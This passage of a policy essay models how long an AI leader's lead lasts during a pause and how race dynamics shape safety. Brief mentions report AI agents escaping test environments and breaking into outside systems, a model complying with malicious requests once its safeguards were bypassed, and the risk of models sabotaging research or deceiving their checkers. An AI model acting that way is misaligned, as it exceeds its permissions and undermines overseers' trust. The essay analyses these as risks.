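*F* is the follower's capability and *L* is the leader's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows at the rate γ as the follower adds compute. It also grows as the follower's models get better at helping with research, which the ratio φ(F)/φ(0) measures. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower moves ahead.

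Gan first solves a simpler version in which the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*. Let G₀ be the gap when the leader halts. Then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

lag = G₀/(a + δG₀)

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the time of the halt. The formula for the lag assumes the follower had been keeping pace until then.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.3% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower starts at 16.7 points a month, so its lag is six months. After the leader halts, the gap closes like this:

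| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. While the leader was still advancing, the gap stayed wide, so diffusion stayed fast.

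This assumes that diffusion is proportional to the gap, so it slows as the follower catches up. That is plausible for methods that spread through papers and staff, but less plausible for distillation, since a follower can keep training on the outputs of a halted leader's best model. It is plainly wrong for stolen weights, which close the whole gap at once. If diffusion didn't slow at all, the follower in the example would catch up in six months.

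### Where the 12 months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calibration. He took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose *a* and δ to reproduce both. The model's contribution is the amount of copying that those two numbers imply. In the full version, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. In the simpler version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

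The calibration also makes the follower very weak on its own. At the same capability, its research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. With his research elasticity of one half, this is equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. He then tries stronger followers, and the table adds the compute each would need, assuming the same elasticity. All start six months behind, and the first four start at the same speed.

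| Progress from diffusion | Compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% | about 7% | 9.1 months | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 months | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.37 | 1.22 |

Even without diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to repeat six months of the leader's work, because it has more compute than the leader had at the time. With some diffusion, it would be faster still.

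Twelve months therefore looks optimistic for the United States and China. If China has a tenth of America's compute and uses it equally well, it falls between the second and third rows, with a catch-up time of about eight or nine months. A Chinese lab competing with an American lab that has 3.5 times its compute falls between the third and fourth rows, with a catch-up time of about seven months. The same lag can give very different amounts of time, and compute is one of the main reasons.

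### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the last two columns of the table, both countries agree to pause capability research, so the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep buying chips. With Gan's six-month doubling time, each side has 16 times as much compute after 24 months and could do research four times as fast.

If the follower then cheats, its own research starts four times as fast as it would have at the beginning, while diffusion is no faster. In the simple example above, the follower's own research rises from 3.4 points a month to 13.6, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to just over five. The full model gives 5.74 months. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would prevent this, because nothing else in the model shortens the catch-up time.

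The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that window. Suppose inspectors are certain to detect a secret programme within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower needs only 8.61 months, so it could already be ahead by the time inspectors detect the programme.

Gan uses the shrinking window to calculate how long an agreement could last. In his example, each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, an open race follows. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. As the window shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, the countries are no longer willing to pay for that monitoring once the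 window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

That date is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date moves up to month 10.9. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. A 32% chance of detection means that about two thirds of attempts to cheat would succeed.

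Gan also assumes that both countries would do equally well in a race. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal. Gan's model partly supports this argument. If the leader could expect 60% of the control that a race would decide, instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

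Even a pause that nobody breaks may do little for safety if the follower is careless afterwards. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed race by one country carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and assumes a follower that learns about safety half as fast. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%, provided that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side. If the follower continues to the end of its own development, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. That 94% falls to 62% if the follower does as much safety research as the leader normally does, and to 47% if it instead adopts half of what the leader learns. Sharing safety results could therefore matter more than a few extra months of lead.

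### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can gain more time for safety by continuing some capability research. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If both normally spend half their compute on capability research, the leader can meet that condition by spending only as much compute on it as the follower does. That is 5% of the leader's compute if the follower has a tenth as much compute, and 14% if the follower has 1/3.5 as much.

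A leader that meets this minimum stays in first place, but its lead shrinks as diffusion helps the follower catch up. Eventually the two are almost level, and the leader has no time left to react to a surprise.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several rules for American companies, from a temporary pause to a limit on the risk each company may create. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving users and 25% on safety work that they publish. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

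Gan tests these kinds of rules against a follower that keeps racing. Giving 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout lowers the global risk from 80% to 41%. A monthly limit on risk raises it to 97%, and requiring older models for research raises it to 87%. The last two rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets a careless follower catch up then. The exact percentages depend on Gan's assumed risks, but the result is a useful warning that a rule can make one company safer and the world less safe if it leaves the follower free to race.

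### Can the United States afford it?

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States would lose too much by doing it. His argument has four premises.

He first claims that pacing may slow progress only a little. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. In the summer of 2026 its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, and the company later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided these setbacks. This is a fair point about mild pacing, but a policy that delays progress by a year, as Larsen and Dean propose, would lose much more time than the setbacks did.

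The second premise is that slowing down gives labs time to protect themselves against spies. Parrack says the labs are not on track to withstand an attack by a foreign state and would probably need help.

Third, he argues that more compute makes research faster, so that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast. The United States could therefore use up some of its lead on safety and security, then match China's research speed with only a fraction of its own compute. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as China does and extend its lead, leaving the rest for safety.

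Even if the two countries' models stayed equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack concludes that the country's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, which pacing doesn't use up, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

The third premise holds only if the second does. With an elasticity of one half, twice the compute makAmerican research 1.41 times as fast as China's own research. But China also advances by diffusion. In Gan's simpler model, the American lead grows only if diffusion supplies less than about 29% of China's progress. His calibration puts that share at 81%, which would shrink the lead to a small fraction of its original size. Parrack's plan to slow down and still extend the lead therefore works only after the labs have stopped most of the copying.

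However, heavy copying helps a leader that wants to slow down. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing AI development in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse methods to steal. The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could therefore slow global progress without a treaty. It calls this idea speculation and points out that nobody knows how much of a Chinese model's capability comes from American ones. It also suggests that American labs could slow their public releases while continuing to progress internally. That might preserve their lead, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time before the labs built something dangerous.

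Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, also bases its argument on America's compute, which it puts at ten times China's and growing. The opposing view is that the lead has to come first. IFP recommends extending it through tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights, to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks. Both positions depend on the United States keeping its chips and secrets, but they differ on whether it can safely slow down before it has secured them.

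### What could go wrong

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Capping research compute is a serious risk for a leader whose rival might pool its chips. CSIS judges that China might keep up with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips by concentrating its supply. If OpenAI gives half its compute to research, then at the end of 2026 it may have nearly twice as much research compute as a Chinese project with two thirds of the country's chips. If research were capped at 15% of OpenAI's compute, it would have only about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, and the Chinese project would have 1.7 times as much. A cap that keeps the leader ahead of separate Chinese companies may therefore leave it behind a national project. The government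 could raise the cap if it noticed in time that China had begun to pool its chips.

A failure of export controls would take longer to have an effect, because China would have to buy and install the chips. It would still undermine the premise on which Parrack relies most. In one of the two scenarios in Anthropic's paper on 2028, the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies quickly use them to catch up with the frontier. In Gan's table, a follower that goes from 7% of the leader's compute to 50% cuts its catch-up time from 9.1 months to six. If this happened during a long pause, the window would shrink because the follower's share of compute and the total would both be rising.

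The United States could lose its lead by accident because nobody can measure it precisely. A single model's score on Epoch AI's index can be uncertain by about seven months of progress, and a Chinese lab could keep its best model secret. A leader that pauses development and plans to restart just before the follower catches up will sometimes restart too late. Before deciding how long to stop, it should take the estimated catch-up time and subtract the time it needs to notice a threat and resume work.

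Parrack's third premise suggests that such a mistake need not be permanent. If the two sides were level and the American lab did research 1.9 times as fast, it would regain a six-month lead in just under seven months, assuming nothing leaked. Similarly, in Gan's calibration, a follower that keeps racing while the leader pauses for 36 months pulls ahead, but the leader still reaches the end of the scale first after it restarts. The remaining danger is what the follower might do with its more capable models while it is ahead.

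### Losing the lead overnight

Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead, and Parrack says the American lead can't be relied on until labs are better protected. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues expect that as labs automate their research, model weights and unpublished methods will become more valuable to foreign intelligence services, rival companies and even AI agents.

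The AI Futures Project disagrees that theft would be decisive. In its scenario, China steals algorithmic secrets and finished models but still trails by three to six months through 2028, because it lacks the compute to build on what it stole. A scenario isn't evidence that theft would work out this way, but the mechanism makes sense, because a thief who gets the leader's current model still has to develop the next one.

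The argument is much weaker for a leader that has paused development. A leader that is still improving its models can pull ahead again after a theft, but one that has paused has no next model on the way. If a rival steals its best model in the third month of a planned ten-month pause, the rival needs no more time to catch up, and the lead no longer protects the remaining seven months. A long pause therefore needs better security than a race does.

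Security also lengthens the time available. Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months. If a lab could halve diffusion with three months of security work, it would gain almost as much time as it spent.

### What the safety work needs

The margin also depends on how long the safety work takes, and estimates of that are even less certain. Some of the work mainly needs calendar time, because governments have to pass laws, negotiate agreements and build ways of checking compliance. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how AI chips are being used. Training more specialists and negotiating agreements would take time even with more chips.

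Other work needs compute, such as testing models and running experiments on how to control them. Gan assumes that extra compute helps only moderately:

speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share of compute / 5%)

Under Gan's formula, a lab that stops capability research and raises safety from 5% of its compute to 55% has 11 times as much compute for safety, but learns only 2.2 times as fast. A safety project that would have taken a year takes about five and a half months. If learning were proportional to compute, it would take about one month. The formula also uses only safety's share of a lab's compute, so a lab with nine times as many chips learns no faster with the same share. That assumption removes one of the main advantages a compute lead might have, and Gan offers no measurements to support it.

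Some safety work may depend most on access to very capable models. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days, about as long as two human researchers did. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. This shows strong models can speed up at least some safety research, though this problem had a clear numerical score, and such problems suit them best.

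Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar distinction in an essay for Forethought (2026), a research group that studies rapid AI progress. Empirical alignment research, meaning experiments on how to make models follow their developers' intentions, needs almost the same abilities as research on making models more capable, so AI will probably learn to do both at about the same time. Conceptual research, which works out what developers should aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because it is hard to check whether an answer is progress. He also mentions direct work on a particular model, such as auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt guesses that most of the risk of losing control comes later, once AI is superhuman even at tasks whose results are hard to check, but says he is mostly uncertain.

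If safety research needs the most capable models, stopping early gains less. Suppose the catch-up time is eight months, and a safety problem would take 15 months to solve with today's models but only five with models the leader could build in half a year. If the leader stops now, its rival catches up seven months before the problem is solved, but if it stops half a year later with the same lead, it solves the problem with three months to spare. Gan's calibration leaves out this effect, because it assumes that a month of safety research is as productive with weak models as with strong ones. Even so, when he lengthens the race from 18 months to 36, the leader's best time to pause moves from the start to almost 15 months in.

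If the leader waits for a better research assistant, it has to train a more dangerous model before it has solved the safety problem. The follower may soon copy that model, and the leader has to trust the model's work. Lifland and colleagues favour older models for automated AI research partly because a sufficiently capable model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. The best time to stop would be when models are already very useful for safety research but cannot yet deceive the people who check their work. Nobody knows how long that period will last, or whether it will exist for conceptual work, where useful research and dangerous scheming both require good judgement about questions without checkable answers.

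## When a lead reduces racing and when it feeds it

A leader may have enough time for safety work and still not use it, because it fears losing the race if it slows down. Whether that fear is justified depends on how its rivals would respond. In some models of this contest, a bigger lead makes everyone more careful, but in others, trying to get a bigger lead makes the race more dangerous.

### When a leader can afford caution

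*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a strength *c*, its ability to build AI (which would include its compute), and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

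The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

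Suppose two teams know each other's strength, and the leader is stronger by Δ. To win, the follower must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can get almost *s* − Δ by overtaking, or *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. It has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means:

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

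For example, suppose the enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2. The leader would like to set its safety at 0.5. The follower would then get 0.10 by letting the leader win, but almost 0.30 by overtaking, so it cuts its own safety to just below 0.30. The leader cuts its safety in response, and both keep cutting until the leader reaches 0.25. At that point the follower gets 0.05 either way and stops trying to overtake. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 75%.

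| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

Halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's strength at random between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

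| Teams | No team knows any strength, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own strength, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If strengths go up to 5 and the enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

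Information about teams' strength raises the risk because two teams that know they are almost level can each see that a small cut in safety would change the result of the race. A team that knows nothing about anyone's strength can't tell whether such a cut would make a difference.

The model is very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest score always wins. Strength and safety are on the same scale, and nobody knows how many months of lead, or how many chips, correspond to a Δ of 0.2.

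### Races that depend partly on luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. The chance that a country wins depends on its lead in score, *d*, and on the decisiveness of the race, *m*:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

A country with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. Countries have more to gain from cutting corners when a small lead is likely to decide the race, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

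The atomic bomb seems to fit this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to get it first. It tested the first bomb in 1945 even though Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had suggested this was very unlikely, but the physicists still worried. Scaling laws make the results of a large AI training run more predictable than a bomb was in 1940, which suggests that an AI race could be fairly decisive.

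The effect of sharing information also depends on luck. Countries that learn each other's strength may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut their precautions if they find they are close. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, shared information makes the race safer if *m* is below 6 and more dangerous if *m* is above 6. So publishing a compute ratio of ten to one might calm a race, while reports that the follower has almost caught up could intensify it.

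### Rivals that can respond

In both models, the competitors commit to a level of safety and can't react later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 (no progress) and 1 (the speed of a racing firm). If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

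The result depends on the rate of disaster that the firms would face if they raced:

| Rate of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only, out of these two |

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the safe speed gives up less growth.

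Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 0.345 from racing from the start and 0.340 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. If both firms pace once they are level, each gets 0.40, so the leader would slow down if it expected the follower to pace after catching up. Here being careful involves giving up the lead, whereas the leader in Armstrong's model needs its lead to be careful.

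Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only after six months, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing will have gained three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Between the limits, pacing may therefore survive only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR see what a company's internal models can do. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that can't restart once they stop. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

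Armstrong's result seems to favour secrecy, while Fudenberg and Koh's seems to favour transparency. They differ because Armstrong's teams can't adjust their caution to what a rival does, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, since they watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to the rivalry between AI labs, so their advice is probably the better guide.

### Three companies racing for a prize

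Gan also calculates the outcome of a race between three equal labs to reach the top of his capability scale. When each lab chooses for itself, all three put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthen the race to 69 months, with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. If the rule could delay the finish by only 12 months, the chance would still be 47%.

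The labs race for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize that makes up half the value at stake. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating any one rival by 2.5. Some lab will win the prize however fast they all go, so the labs as a group gain nothing from this contest. Second, a catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss when deciding how fast to go.

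Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the whole race. At full speed the total is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that lowers the total by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075), and π the prize's share of the value at stake (0.5). The result is 0.0825, of which 0.075 comes from the contest. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay if it lowered the total by as little as 0.0025.

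| Situation | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only its share of the hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if the shared-hazard problem is removed first, because each problem makes the other worse. The average of these two figures is 65% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%.

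All these figures depend on scenario assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumed the size of the prize, then chose the contest's sensitivity so that the labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to explain racing at the assumed speed, but it can't show that this rivalry causes real labs to race.

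Under the same assumptions, two labs would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four labs would put in 95% and face an 81% chance. Forcing all three labs to spend 25% of their compute on safety would lower the risk only to 53.6%, because they would respond by raising research to 75%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

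Another way to slow the race in this model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research then advances all three labs together, so it affects the shared danger and everyone's finishing date in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the danger against the finishing date as the whole industry would, and slows to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some results. Foreign rivals would also read the papers, so a country that used this method to slow the race among its own companies could lose its lead over other countries.

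### Would a longer national lead calm the race?

Anthropic believes a lead of one to two years over China would ease the pressure on companies to rush and on governments not to regulate, and would make safety talks with China more productive.

Armstrong's model supports the idea that a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. Applying the model to the United States and China requires three further assumptions.

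**The foreign rival is only part of the pressure to race.** The three labs in Gan's model race without a foreign rival, and American labs would still fear one another if China fell two years behind. The foreign rival probably matters more to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A longer lead would weaken that objection to a law binding all American labs. This is where Anthropic's argument is most convincing, though Congress might still not pass such a law.

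A lead has to be large enough to reduce racing. In Armstrong's model, a partial lead allows only partial caution. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind those of the US, a much smaller lead than Anthropic hopes for.

**The lead belongs to someone able to slow down.** No single American company controls the national lead. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The companies could try to agree on a pace, but competition law might hinder this. Gan notes that even regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The government could require all of them to slow down, so the third premise holds only if it is willing to do so.

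Even with a lead, somebody has to choose to slow down. In the more hopeful of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, and American labs are still releasing models with large jumps in capability. The lead gives governments time to write rules, but the scenario doesn't include a slowdown.

### How pursuing a lead can feed the race

When one country arms to protect itself, a rival may feel less safe and arm in response, which leaves the first no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can arise even if neither side wants to attack, because each has to guess what the other will do with its new strength. In Gan's model of two countries, both can gain from a pause they can verify, but racing remains a stable outcome because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

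In Armstrong's model, enmity is fixed, but a country that openly seeks a decisive lead may increase it. If China came to believe that the United States would use its lead to dictate terms, and its enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the United States would need twice the lead to maintain the same level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar effect. It argues that self-interest could lead rival countries to a moratorium on superintelligence even if racing carried only a 15% risk of catastrophe. But one of its main variables is how much the winner gains over the loser, and a country that expects to be subordinated if it loses has more reason to race despite the risk.

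An article in Lawfare suggests that American chip controls have already backfired, and that denying chips to China may have sped up the loss of the lead it was meant to protect. The gap did narrow, but the controls leaked too much to be a fair test. Anthropic points out that China's main programmes to build its own chip industry began years before the controls, and Brookings likewise traces China's national AI plan to 2017. So at least part of what looks like a response to the controls was already under way.

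Followers may also take more risks than leaders. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, countries decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. A follower with little chance of winning waits. But when the rivals are very hostile, a fairly capable follower cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. With hostile rivals, a moderate lead can therefore be more dangerous than no lead, although a very large one is safer. A policy that widened the United States' lead from small to moderate could increase the risk, even if widening it much further would reduce it.

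*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) looked for this behaviour in 338 people playing a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

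In the experiment, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. The evidence is weak, because the comparison wasn't part of the original plan and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The effect also appeared only among players who had made a safe choice in the round before. A rival's behaviour predicted a player's choice better than being ahead or behind did. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would choose it too nearly doubled. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people would gamble with a danger that everyone shares.

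Chinese labs seem less careful than American ones. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government tested models using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Being behind could explain this, but so could different laws, less money for safety staff, or customers who don't ask for safety. If being behind is the cause, a longer American lead might make Chinese labs even less careful, unless it convinced them that they couldn't win.

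### The missile race

The Soviet-American missile race of the 1950s and 1960s is one test of how rivals respond to a lead. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He wanted the United States to believe it was far behind and give way to Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959.

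The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and started building them as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had about 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. It kept building despite this ten-to-one lead and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the first part of this story to secrecy. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them, so the United States couldn't tell whether competing was hopeless. They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and under it they have accepted peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing.

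Secrecy explains less of what happened after 1961. The United States knew by then that it was well ahead, yet it built another thousand missiles. Some of these were probably already on order, and generals and manufacturers had their own reasons to want more. The Soviet Union knew it was behind and kept building for the rest of the decade. When the two countries first agreed to limit these missiles, in 1972, it had about 1,600 launchers and the United States had 1,054.

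This history supports the claim that rivals respond to being outbuilt. It also counts against Anthropic's view that a country negotiates best from far ahead, since the limits came only after the weaker side had caught up in numbers. But it is a single case, and the Soviet Union could make its own missiles, while China still depends on foreign chips for much of its computing power, so a follower in AI may be unable to respond, at least for some years. The missile race also doesn't show that followers cut corners on safety, because the two countries competed mostly on the number of missiles.

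### Sabotage

In Armstrong's model, a follower that can't win by cutting its own safety has to let the leader finish, but a real government could try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

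A lead large enough for complete safety in Armstrong's model may also be large enough to provoke an attack. If enmity is 0.8, the follower gets 0.2 when the leader finishes safely. Suppose successful sabotage would keep the technology from both sides for years, which the follower values at 0.5, and failed sabotage would start a war as bad as a disaster, which is worth 0. The follower then gains from attacking if its chance of success is above 40%. If enmity is 0.4, the follower gets 0.6 when the leader finishes safely, which is more than it would get from a successful attack.

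Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a country that expects it has less reason to try for dominance. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, however. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a follower has to sabotage the leader's project before the leader makes a decisive advance, and may not know when that will be. The leader can spread its work over many sites, protect them better and keep copies of its models elsewhere. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. Bombing an American data centre would risk war with a nuclear power, so the United States might not believe a threat to do so.

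The follower's estimate of how soon the leader will succeed could matter as much as the size of the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on countries seeking new weapons, in which the estimated time to completion predicted preventive war better than whether a programme existed. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show how close the models inside are to a breakthrough. A government that can see the leader's chips but has to guess its progress could attack a project that is still years from success.

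## What leaders have done with their leads

If a lead makes developers more careful, those furthest ahead should wait longest before training or releasing their next model. Leading developers have publicly held back a model or a training run at least six times.

| What the developer held back | Its position at the time | How long | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–2023 | About a year ahead, as it turned out | Seven months from the end of training to release | Testing and safety training |
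| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Months ahead of China, with OpenAI close | Nine weeks of limited access | The model's hacking skills |
| OpenAI's frontier training, July 2026 | Close contest with Anthropic | Two weeks, and about a month for the largest run | Agent incident |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Same | Three and a half weeks | A threshold in OpenAI's own rules |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | Same | No end date given | Agent incident |
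| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Same | Cancelled | Poor results in safety tests |

A lead was not the immediate cause of any of these delays, but it could have reduced the downsides of a delay enough for the leader to accept it. The details of each case give some idea of whether it did.

### Holding back a finished model

OpenAI had the most time to spare with GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and said it had spent six months making the model safer. No other company clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year after its release, and the first Chinese model to do so took 14 months.

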